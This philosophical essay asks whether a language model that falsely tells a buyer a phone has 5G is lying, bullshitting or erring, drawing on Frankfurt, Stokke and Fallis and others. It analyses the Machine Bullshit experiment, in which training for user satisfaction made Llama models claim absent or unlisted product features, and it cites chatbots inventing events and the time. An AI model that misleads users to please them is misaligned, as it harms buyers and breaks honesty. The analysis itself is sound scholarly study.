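# Theories of belief and the difference between a lying and a bullshitting language model

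## What separates lying, bullshitting and honest error

A speaker who presents a statement as true while believing it is false is lying. One who makes a statement without regard to whether it is true is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. One who makes a false statement while believing it is true has made an honest error. People now apply all three descriptions to language models. Whether any of them fits depends on whether a model believes anything, and on what believing something would consist in for a model. Philosophers disagree about what belief consists in even for humans.

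An online shop gives its chatbot a table of features for every phone it sells. The table lists the cheapest phone as not supporting 5G. A buyer, who can see only the price, asks whether that phone has 5G, and the chatbot says it does. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up to measure how far models disregard the truth. The buyer ends up with the wrong phone whatever the reason for the false answer, but there is more than one possible reason. The chatbot may have registered the entry and contradicted it to make the sale. It may have produced a "yes" that had nothing to do with the entry. Or it may have mixed up two rows of the table.

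### How a language model works

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Given a text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The trained network continues texts plausibly, whether the text is an encyclopedia entry or a con man's letter.

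Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. Raters often prefer true answers, but the training rewards whatever they rate highly. If buyers like to hear "yes" and rate the conversation before trying the phone, the training favours "yes".

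As the network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. They can then investigate whether a model that answers "yes" internally represents something like "no". One network can also produce text in the voice of many characters, or personas. The default persona is usually a helpful assistant, but a few lines of instructions can change it to a pirate or a pushy salesman.

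### Lying

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four conditions for the definition it treats as traditional: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

On this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has lied even though what he said was true. If the shop's table were out of date and the phone did have 5G, an assistant that believed the table and still said "yes" would also have lied by saying something true. In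 an honest error, the speaker says something false and believes it. Someone who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are none. Some philosophers add that a lie must be false, but this makes no difference in the original example, where the phone lacks 5G.

The main dispute about the definition of lying is whether it requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a witness gives false testimony because the defendant's associates will kill him otherwise. He does not want the jury or anyone else to believe him, and he may well know that nobody will. Many philosophers think he is still lying, so they drop the intention from the definition. The choice of definition matters for language models because it changes what a critic has to show. If lying requires the intention, a critic of the assistant has to show both that it believed the phone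 lacked 5G and that it aimed to give the buyer a false belief. Without the requirement, showing the first is enough, as long as the assistant put its answer forward as true. It makes sense to try the less demanding definition first, since an answer that isn't a lie under it isn't a lie under the stricter one either.

A few writers would also loosen the belief condition. Thomas Carson holds that a speaker can lie without believing the statement false, so long as she does not believe it true. Seana Shiffrin holds that speakers who are agnostic about a claim but assert it without qualification are lying. By that standard, an assistant that answered "yes" when its table had a blank under 5G would be lying, and much of what Frankfurt calls bullshit would become a kind of lying. Under the usual condition, that the speaker believes the statement is false, bullshit can be separate from lying.

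### Bullshit

Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* uses an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her she did not know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, the complaint is that Pascal was not even trying to get it right, rather than that she lied, since she did feel bad, or made a careless mistake. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

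A liar has to think he knows the truth, and he shapes his falsehood around it. Most people treat a statement's falsity as some reason not to make it, while the rare liar who loves falsehood for its own sake treats it as a reason to go ahead. The bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way, and what he says may even be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable because of how it was made. The bullshitter poses as someone reporting the facts and hides that the truth of what he says is of no central interest to him.

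In his original essay, Frankfurt wrote as though the bullshitter's statement rested on no belief at all, true or false. About two decades later, he accepted that someone can lie and bullshit at once, in a passage about advertisers that Stokke and Fallis (2025) quote in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*. Frankfurt presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, which makes it bullshit, but if they also happen to know that the product is worse than they claim, they are lying as well. Stokke and Fallis add the example of an orator who wants to look patriotic and tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, though she has researched it and concluded that it is false. She is lying because she asserts what she believes to be false, and she is also bullshitting because she would have told the story whatever she had concluded.

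Bullshitting therefore does not require ignorance. A human seller can know every specification and still bullshit, because he tells all his customers "yes" without consulting what he knows. Similarly, if a probe finds "no 5G" in a language model's activations, that at most rules out bullshitting from ignorance. The model could still have the belief and not use it when it answers.

Stokke and Fallis describe the indifference differently from Frankfurt. They think of conversation as a joint inquiry in which people pool true information by answering smaller questions, such as "Does this phone have 5G?". Cova (2024) quotes their formal definition in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* before attacking it. Roughly, a speaker bullshits on a question when she offers an answer without caring whether her evidence suggests that it is true or false. A liar does care, because she wants the question settled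 on a particular answer that she believes is false.

Stokke and Fallis describe a human case much like that of the shopping assistant. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella. Knowing that he is going to Chicago, she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. In earlier work, Stokke and Fallis classed such speakers as liars but not bullshitters. Louise raises the question of Chicago's weather and cares how it is answered, whereas the orator doesn't care about settling any question about Washington. In 2025 they explore the contrary verdict, that Louise is also bullshitting, because she would say the same thing to make the sale whatever she believed about the rain. They also discuss the more radical view that anyone who lies for an ulterior purpose is bullshitting. This would leave hardly any plain lies, since nearly all liars have an ulterior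 purpose.

Specialists are thus undecided about a human seller even when the story stipulates her beliefs, and no theory of belief will settle that question. Still, the classification depends mostly on what the speaker believes and whether that belief affected what she said. Applying these two criteria to the assistant's "yes" gives the following verdicts.

| What the assistant believes | What the belief does | Verdict |
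|---|---|---|
| The phone lacks 5G | Shapes the answer and the talk around it | Lie |
| The phone lacks 5G | Nothing | Lie and bullshit at once |
| The phone has 5G, after a misreading | Produces the "yes" | Honest error |
| The phone has 5G, after a misreading | Nothing | Bullshit that the assistant happens to believe |
| Nothing either way | There is no belief to do anything | Bullshit |

Someone who thinks lying requires an intention to deceive could deny that an assistant with an idle belief is both lying and bullshitting, and say it is only bullshitting.

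Several critics think that bullshitters can care about the truth, contrary to Frankfurt's account. Carson describes a politician who responds to an interviewer's question about abortion and the Supreme Court with safe remarks about the Court's importance and the many factors that bear on a nomination. She is bullshitting, but she takes great care to say nothing false. Stokke and Fallis can accommodate this case, since she does not care about answering the question. Cova gives examples in which the bullshitter does answer the question. A French menu describes fish and potatoes as a "fisherman's hodgepodge" on finely crushed puree. A student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes on his CV that he was responsible for data management and integrity. Both writers want their words to correspond to the facts, but the result is still bullshit. Other critics point to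 sincere believers in astrology, who care about the truth but inquire badly.

Cova concludes that bullshit depends on the claim rather than the speaker's attitude, and that a claim is bullshit when it looks interesting at first but turns out on inspection not to be. Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, also finds no consensus on a definition, and focuses instead on responsibility, which liars have to take for what they say and bullshitters manage to avoid. These critics are right that English speakers call more things bullshit than Frankfurt described. Cova's definition would also let us judge a language model's claims without asking what the model believes. But it would no longer separate the seller who hides a fact from the seller who never looked, which is the difference at issue in the phone example. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater also use Frankfurt's notion when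 they call ChatGPT's output bullshit.

### Why changing the facts does not settle it

An experimenter can edit the table so that the phone does support 5G, then ask the language model again. If the answer is "yes" both times, it does not depend on the facts, and that looks like indifference.

But a liar who wants the sale gives the same pair of answers. He says "yes" whether he believes that the phone has 5G or that it lacks it, because he expects that answer to sell the phone, so he lies only in the second case. Only a liar who loves falsehood for its own sake would switch, saying "no" when he believes that the phone has 5G. The experiment therefore separates sellers who report what they believe from sellers who do not, but the second group includes both liars and bullshitters.

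Stokke and Fallis avoid this by including the speaker's reasons in the test. They propose that a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed or disbelieved it. Their example of a plain liar is Jerry, who gets out of a dinner invitation by inventing a dinner with his mother. If that dinner had been real, he would have mentioned it because it was real, so his reasons change with his beliefs. Louise's reason is to make the sale, whether she believes what she says or not.

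They consider the natural objection that Louise, had she believed in the rain, would have mentioned it because it was true and merely been glad that it helped the sale. They reply that one could still rebuke her with "You're just saying that it's always raining to sell the umbrella!", while the matching rebuke to a Jerry who really had a dinner would not work. This judgement about the most natural way to fill in two short stories may be correct, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot. Readers can supply Louise's motives because they have met salespeople, but whether the assistant has reasons, and what they are, is part of the dispute.

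Frankfurt's description of lying suggests better evidence. A liar inserts one falsehood at a particular point among facts that he otherwise accepts, and has to work around those facts. A bullshitter is ready to fake the surroundings as well and has no particular point to protect. A lying assistant and a bullshitting one might therefore behave differently in the rest of the conversation:

- The liar has a reason to steer the buyer away from the specification sheet. The bullshitter may link to it in the next sentence.
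- If the buyer mentions that he will test the phone before paying, the liar has a reason to back down, or to find some excuse in advance for a missing signal.
- When the buyer later asks which contract to take, the liar has to cover its tracks and recommend one with 5G. The bullshitter may recommend a 4G contract "to match the phone" and not register the contradiction.

None of these signs is conclusive. Frankfurt grants that the bullshitter pays attention to the facts insofar as they affect whether he gets away with what he says, so a careful one might hide the specification sheet too, and would then differ little from a liar. Training might also have produced an assistant that keeps every buyer away from every specification sheet. It would be stronger evidence if the assistant diverted the buyer when the table has "no" but not when it has "yes". That would show that it has registered the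 entry and is using it in some way, even though its answer about 5G never varies.

### What a theory of belief has to supply

To decide between the verdicts on the assistant, one needs a theory of belief that meets three requirements.

The independence requirement is that something other than the statement being judged must determine what the assistant believes. If saying "yes" were enough to count as believing it, no speaker could lie, and every falsehood would be an honest error. The entry in the table is independent of the statement, but it is not enough alone, because it shows what information the shop supplied and not what the assistant concluded from it. Better candidates are the assistant's answer when a stock clerk asks the same question with no sale at stake, its advice about contracts, or a probe's reading. A theory of belief must specify which of these count and what to conclude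 when they conflict.

There must also be a fact about whether the belief influenced the statement, which is the guidance requirement. This influence is the only difference between a lie and bullshit accompanied by an idle belief. In the example, it must be either true or false that "this phone lacks 5G" played a part in why the assistant said "yes" and in how it handled the buyer afterwards. The influence need not show in the word "yes" itself, as the edited table demonstrated. A theory could meet the independence requirement and still fail this one, if it could identify what the assistant believed but not whether that belief influenced what it said.

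Finally, for a statement to be a lie, the belief and the statement must belong to the same speaker (the bearer requirement). A messenger who delivers a false message in good faith has not lied, even if the sender has. An actor who knows that there is no ghost does not lie when his character reports one. In the case of the shopping assistant, the speaker could be the shop's owner, the network or the persona. The owner knows that the phone lacks 5G but did not write the answer. The network may carry the information in its activations. The persona, a cheerful salesman described in the shop's instructions, might believe in every product he sells. If the belief "no 5G" belongs to the network and the answer "yes" belongs to the salesman, then neither has said something they believe to be false.

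Philosophers have three main theories of belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs appear in the best explanation of its behaviour as rational. Dispositionalists hold that believing the phone lacks 5G means being disposed to act and react as if it lacked 5G. Representationalists hold that believing this means having an internal representation of the phone as lacking 5G, which plays the role of belief in reasoning and action.

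### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

To lie or bullshit, a speaker must assert something, that is, put it forward as true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, illustrate the difference between asserting a sentence and merely saying it with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. A pupil can, however, sensibly read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add the second half as her own comment. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 language models on such cases. When the models reasoned before answering, switching from assertion to reading aloud raised their acceptance of the odd sentence by 53 percentage points on average, against 6 points for a harmless control sentence. So the models are fairly good at judging when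 other speakers assert something. This does not mean that the models make assertions themselves, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that they learned the puzzle as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that present models cannot assert. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Prediction training alone does not give a model's outputs a descriptive function, although further training for correctness may. The sanction condition is harder to meet. It requires that others track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself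 after enough complaints. People track its reliability and it responds, but it asserts nothing because nothing is bad for it. They think the same is true of current chatbots, since there is little reason to suppose that they are conscious or care about anything. Almotahari (2025) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that if chatbots were cooperative partners in conversation, people would owe them cooperation in return, and people do not.

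Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give several reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots switch between stating, asking, warning and telling stories, and people worry about falsehoods in their statements but not in their stories. Chatbots also defend what they have stated, explain it, and retract it under pressure, as asserters should. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes a compromise on which users only make believe that the chatbot asserts things. Williams and Bayne reject this because it gives chatbots the same status as pocket calculators. They instead compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She meets some of the requirements for assertion, and some only partly. They call her a proto-asserter, and they think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of strengths.

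If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the assistant's "yes" is strictly neither a lie nor bullshit, whatever the assistant believes. The traditional definition of lying requires only a statement, which is a weaker notion than assertion, but this helps less than one might hope, because a common definition of making a statement also requires beliefs and intentions. If Williams and Bayne are right, the assistant can presumably do something close to lying, so it is still worth asking whether its "yes" is best described as a lie, bullshit or an honest error. The same question arises for a toddler who says "zoo!", who may be fibbing, mistaken or just making a noise she likes.

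Part of this dispute still depends on belief. Williams and Bayne take seriously the objection that a speaker cannot assert something if it has no capacity to believe or disbelieve it. They answer that models have internal states at least somewhat like beliefs, and cite probing studies in support. The strength of that answer depends on what a state has to do to count as a belief.

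## Whether language models can only bullshit, and how indifference to truth is measured

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that all of ChatGPT's answers are bullshit, including the true ones. On their view, the shop assistant bullshits when it says that the cheapest phone has 5G, and it would be bullshitting even if the phone did have 5G. They want "bullshit" to replace "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's confident falsehoods. People who hallucinate normally perceive the world but have misperceived it on this occasion, whereas ChatGPT, they say, was never perceiving or reporting anything.

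If they are right, we don't need a theory of belief to classify the assistant's "yes", because it is bullshit whatever happened inside the network.

### The argument that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit

They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and they divide it into two kinds. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student who hasn't done the reading talks in the seminar as if he had. Soft bullshit lacks that intention, as when somebody talks just for the sake of talking.

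Their case that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind goes roughly like this:

1. Developers design a language model to write text that reads as if a person had written it, not text that is true.
2. The model either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, so it is indifferent to truth.
4. If it has some, they follow its design. It intends to be convincing, so it is again indifferent to truth.
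5. A rock is indifferent to truth too, but the model, unlike the rock, produces sentences that look like statements of fact.
6. So the model is a soft bullshitter.

One objection is that ChatGPT is often right. They reply that people write more truths than chance would produce, so a likely sentence is often true, and that human bullshitters also beat chance because a good bluff contains plenty of truth. They also don't think connecting the model to a database would help, because the model would use the entries to make its text more convincing, not to pass on what the database contains. The shop assistant with its table of features would be an example.

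"ChatGPT is Bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit. It argues that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker. Some philosophers think a function that arises through selection is enough like an intention to count as one, and training is a form of selection. If they are right, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary conversational partner with its own opinions and purposes, and it misleads people about what it is doing whenever it speaks.

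The argument for soft bullshit is attractive because it seems to work whether or not models have minds. Its critics have challenged step 4, step 3 and the usefulness of the conclusion.

### Tracking the truth as a means to something else

Step 4 goes from a claim about what a system is for to a claim about what it takes no account of. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) criticized a similar inference in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, published a year before the paper by Hicks and his colleagues. They were responding to Emily Bender and her co-authors, who called language models "stochastic parrots", and to Murray Shanahan, who argued that a system has no beliefs in the full sense if it only predicts which words follow which.

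Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make a profit. Decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, likewise separates everything an agent cares about, which its utility function represents, from its beliefs, which are a set of probabilities. The agent doesn't care about having accurate probabilities for their own sake, but it chooses badly without them.

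Predicting the next token could work in the same way. A language model that has to continue a product review, a repair manual and a customer's complaint about the same phone will probably do better if it internally tracks whether the phone has 5G. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that every language model must do this. They cite evolutionary models in which an animal does better by misperceiving the payoffs of an encounter, and others in which it does better by not learning from its surroundings at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

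Routledge (2025) makes a related point in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* by comparing word prediction to a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps a walker find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. This alone does little to refute Hicks and his colleagues, who already grant that ChatGPT does better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann's version goes further because it concerns how the model makes the prediction, and allows that the model may be using the fact to do so.

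But a model can use a fact without reporting it. Its training data includes con men's letters, and to continue one well, it helps to distinguish what the con man knows from what he tells his victim. The model then writes the false sentence. The investor might likewise send her subscribers a newsletter that praises whatever shares she wants to sell. Truth-tracking of this kind therefore doesn't show that a model's statements are sincere or that it never bullshits. It does undermine the claim that a model can only bullshit, since a system that tracks the truth for its own ends may have the belief that lying requires and the mistaken belief that honest error requires.

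### Indifference without a mind

Step 3 covers the possibility that the model has no intentions. Fisher (2024) accepts that chatbots behave much like human bullshitters, but she thinks this step undermines step 5. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. On the standard view, saying something requires the right kind of intention, so a model with no intentions says nothing and has no statements whose truth it could be indifferent to.

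The definition of bullshit has to be restricted to something like assertions, which makes the difficulty worse. Wyatt notes in *Output first*, a 2026 talk, that someone who asks a question is not concerned with whether it is true, because questions aren't true or false, and nobody would call it bullshit for that reason. Routledge gives the similar example of an actor rehearsing a script, who is indifferent to the truth of his lines but isn't bullshitting anyone. Routledge concludes that bullshit requires an ulterior motive, which he thinks chatbots lack. Requiring an assertion would also exclude the actor, without requiring a motive. But then the argument needs a model that makes assertions while having no intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything even on more generous assumptions.

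Fisher drops the mental vocabulary and proposes a notion of "mindless bullshitting". A model does this when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. She thinks ordinary next-word generation counts because, as far as anyone knows, it includes no such assessment. But a model need not bullshit if its developers add one. They could have the system compare a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, pass calculations to the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha, or retrieve a document and reproduce its contents.

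In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a soaked prime minister smiling good-naturedly at the photographers. In November, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of this. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had started to check its answers, though she adds that other users were still getting invented stories from similar prompts. The episode shows what checking would achieve, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT was checking its answers.

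On Fisher's account, the check doesn't have to be a good one. A person who believes a bad newspaper and repeats it is mistaken rather than bullshitting, and the same is true of a model that relies on a bad database. In a footnote, she also imagines a model that assesses its sentences and releases only those it has judged false. She suggests that this would be something like lying, not bullshitting.

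Under this definition, a model that assesses a claim is not bullshitting, even if it ignores the result. Suppose that the shop assistant checks the table, finds "no 5G" and says "yes" because it says "yes" to everybody. It has assessed the claim, but the check made no difference to its answer. It is like the orator who researched the cherry tree and would have told the story anyway. Fisher's explanation of the definition handles this case better, because there she asks whether the available information constrains the model's output, which is close to the guidance requirement. That test also makes her verdict on ordinary next-word generation less secure. If Levinstein and Herrmann are right that tracking truth can help prediction, the network may already be assessing claims internally, without a separate check that an observer could identify.

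### A label for every answer

Gunkel and Coghlan, two other critics, object that the conclusion of Hicks and his colleagues applies to chatbots' outputs indiscriminately. Wyatt illustrates the objection with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. He asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to referee a draft of his own, and it finds serious flaws he had missed. The argument implies that both responses are bullshit, which is a natural thing to call the list but an odd thing to call the referee's report.

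They can answer that their label describes how a sentence came about, and that Frankfurt's bullshitter can also say something true and useful. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, similarly complains that the earlier replies in general, including those by Fisher and by Gunkel and Coghlan, address the argument on its own terms only in part or not at all.

But the selectivity objection also works against an account of how sentences are produced, because one model may produce different sentences in different ways. The assistant might read the price off its table and make up the battery life. A theory about processes should distinguish those two answers, and an argument from the system's overall purpose can't. Gunkel and Coghlan add that developers now train many models specifically for correctness, so even the premise about purpose is out of date for those models.

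Wyatt proposes judging outputs alone. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does nothing to further the inquiry's aims, and a system is bullshitting while it runs a process that usually produces such assertions. This definition distinguishes the invented articles from the useful report. It doesn't help decide among the possible explanations of the assistant's "yes", and neither does Cova's definition, on which Wyatt builds.

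Another way to avoid the question of minds is to locate the indifference in the training. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". In his view, an assertion is bullshit when it is governed by the impression it will make rather than the evidence for it, and any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate, will produce bullshit. His example is RLHF. He reports asking a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It replied that it was 3:47 in the afternoon, and when he asked whether it was sure, it apologised and admitted that it had no access to the time. Raters prefer a complete, confident answer to "I don't know", so the training favours the first reply even if nobody intends it to.

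DeVilling overstates his case when he writes that none of the preferences behind RLHF encode truth. A rater who knows the capital of France will mark down a wrong answer. Training stops favoring true answers where raters can't check them or don't bother to, and that varies from one task to another. A more serious problem is that his account doesn't settle whether the assistant is lying or bullshitting. Ratings that reward a pleasing "yes" reward it equally from a model that has registered the missing 5G and conceals it, which would be lying, and from a model that never consults the table.

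So we can't tell how a model arrived at a particular answer from either the system's purpose or the reward it was trained on. A measurement might tell us, if its result can differ between models, or for one model before and after training.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues devised a way to measure a language model's indifference to truth. They compare what the model claims over many questions with its "effective belief", meaning how it internally represents reality. They don't claim that models have beliefs in the human sense.

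For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to its being true, a number between 0 and 1. The claim y is 1 if the model presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case in which one of the two quantities takes only two values. The formula for it is

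r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. When r is near +1, the model claims what it believes, and Liang and colleagues call it sincere. When r is near −1, it claims the opposite of what it believes, which they call lying. In both cases the index is near 0, because the claims depend closely on the beliefs. When r is near 0, the claims are almost uncorrelated with the beliefs and the index is near 1, which they interpret as bullshit.

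A model that sincerely asserts something false also gets a low score, as it should, because the index compares the model's claims with its beliefs rather than with the facts.

Suppose a seller has four phones, and his degrees of belief that each has 5G are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.4. If he claims 5G for only the first two, his mean belief is 0.9 for the phones he makes the claim about (μ₁) and 0.1 for the others (μ₀). He makes the claim about half the phones, so q is 0.5, and r is (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1.

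| Claims about the four phones | r | Index | What the seller is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Telling the truth as he sees it |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | Lying about every phone |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Lying about the second and fourth phones |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Lying about the third phone |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Undefined | Undefined | Saying "yes" to everything |

The seller who claims 1, 0, 0, 1 is a problem for the index, which gives him the highest possible score for bullshit even though he may have good reasons for both lies. He might want to keep the second phone for his brother, and the fourth might have been sitting in the warehouse for a year. He attends to the truth about every phone and departs from it when that benefits him, which is how Frankfurt describes a liar. A liar can get a low score only by lying so seldom that r stays close to +1 and he passes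 for sincere, or by inverting nearly everything, like the rare person who loves falsehood for its own sake.

The seller who always says "yes" has no index, because he never claims that a phone lacks 5G and so μ₀ is undefined. A greedy seller comes close to this case. Suppose he has a hundred phones and believes that fifty of them have 5G with probability 0.9 and the other fifty with probability 0.1. If he claims 5G for all of them except one of the second fifty, r is about 0.10 and the index is about 0.90. He has told 49 deliberate lies, and telling more of them moves his index closer to the value for pure bullshit.

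Correlation also ignores how high the beliefs are. If his beliefs were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and he claimed 5G for the first two, r would again be 1. He would count as perfectly sincere, even though he thought both claims were more likely false than true.

The index therefore measures how well a simple rule, applied to every case, predicts a speaker's claims from his beliefs. A high value is consistent with both indifference and lying for particular purposes. Editing the shop's table and asking again had the same problem.

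### What training for satisfaction did to the shop assistant

The shop example is based on an experiment in which Liang and colleagues used the index. They started with 1,200 shopping scenarios, each with three products. For the cheapest product in each, they varied whether the assistant's table listed the feature the buyer wanted as present, absent or unspecified, which made 3,600 scenarios. They chose the cheapest product because a buyer is happiest to hear that it will do, so the assistant has the most to gain from a false "yes" about it. A second language model then read each conversation and classified what the assistant had claimed about the feature.

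They compared two models from Meta, Llama-2-7b from 2023 and Llama-3-8b from 2024, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Both were small when they came out and are very old by late-2026 standards. The results show what this kind of training can do to a model, but not how often current assistants mislead users. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

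| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The training raised satisfaction as intended, with more than 80% of replies receiving the top rating, but it also made false and unsupported claims the norm. The increase in these claims was larger where the table gave no information. For Llama-3-8b, the odds of a "yes" rose about 21-fold when the feature was unspecified and about 16-fold when it was absent.

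Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely the claims followed the table. This statistic is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, and it fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). They conclude that the model's behaviour became "largely indifferent" to the truth available to it.

"Largely" is fair, but the information in the table still affected the trained Llama-3-8b's answers. If the model had ignored the table, it would have claimed the feature equally often in all three conditions, but the rates were 98%, 85% and 68%. In 26% of the cases where the feature was missing, the model said outright that it was missing, compared with only 1% of the cases where it was present.

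The rise in the index is harder to interpret, because it would occur whether the assistant had become more indifferent to the truth or a more thorough liar. As the example of the seller with a hundred phones shows, once a speaker says "yes" nearly all the time, the correlation between his claims and his beliefs has to be small.

Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, in a different set of scenarios, and got 0.952 and 0.987. Neither asking the models to reason in writing first nor telling them to serve both the customer and the company made a significant difference. These scores deserve less weight than the Marketplace results. The researchers used only scenarios with an unfavourable fact, such as an investment fund's high risk, and counted whether the assistant disclosed it as the "claim", but keeping quiet about a risk is not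 the same as denying it. Also, if a model accepts nearly all of the facts, its beliefs hardly vary, which leaves little for a correlation to measure. The printed correlations don't fit the formula either. For example, the correlation given with the index of 0.952 is −0.48, which would produce an index of 0.52. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since −0.048 would fit, but the difference matters because −0.48 would suggest a fair amount of lying.

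### Whether the false claims are lies

That leaves the 67.9% of cases in which the table showed the feature as absent and the trained assistant claimed it was there. Liang and colleagues speak of "deception" when discussing how training increased these claims, and of indifference when discussing how loosely the claims follow the table. Both descriptions could be right, since a speaker can lie and bullshit at once. But if training had damaged the model's ability to read the table and the claims were honest errors, both would be wrong.

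The researchers reject that last possibility. They compared the claims with p, the measure of belief, and found that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. If they are right, and if p does measure the model's belief, then in most of these cases the model believed that the feature was absent but said it was present. Those statements are lies under any definition that doesn't require an intention to deceive. They are also bullshit if the belief played no part in producing them.

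In the 84.5% of cases with nothing in the table, the assistant's claims are most naturally called bullshit, because it had nothing to base a belief on. By Shiffrin's standard, though, they would be lies too.

All of this depends on p. To get it, the researchers asked the model what it believed about the product and told it to reply with only 1 if the product had the feature or 2 if it did not. They took p from the probability the model gave to the first token of its reply, so p is the model's tendency to write "1" in a multiple-choice test.

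The belief test has no option for missing information. An assistant that has registered a blank entry must still answer 1 or 2, so its p will reflect whatever tips it toward one answer, perhaps a guess about phones in general or a habit of picking the first option. The question used to classify its claims had a third option, for uncertainty, so belief and claim were measured on different scales in the condition where unsupported claims were most common. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

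A second difficulty is that the test also relies on the model's answer to a question. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not look up an internal record of them. It only has to produce a reply that makes sense given its training. The quiz minimally meets the independence requirement because the model's reply is separate from its statement to the buyer, as it would be if the assistant were asked again in the role of a stock clerk. But the same training shaped both. If RLHF had taught the model to answer "yes" to any question about a feature, p would have risen along with the claims, and the 67.9% would have looked like honest errors instead of lies, even if the model's representation of the phone had stayed the same. In fact, p did not simply follow the claims, which is some evidence that the quiz measures more than a general habit of saying "yes".

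Even an accurate p would not show what effect the belief had on the assistant's answers. The assistant may have represented "no 5G" while selling and avoided saying so, or it may be able to read the entry from the table when quizzed but never do so while selling. On average, it claimed an absent feature less often than an unspecified one, which suggests that the entry sometimes stopped it from claiming the feature. The averages don't show whether the entry had any influence in the conversations where it said "yes" anyway.

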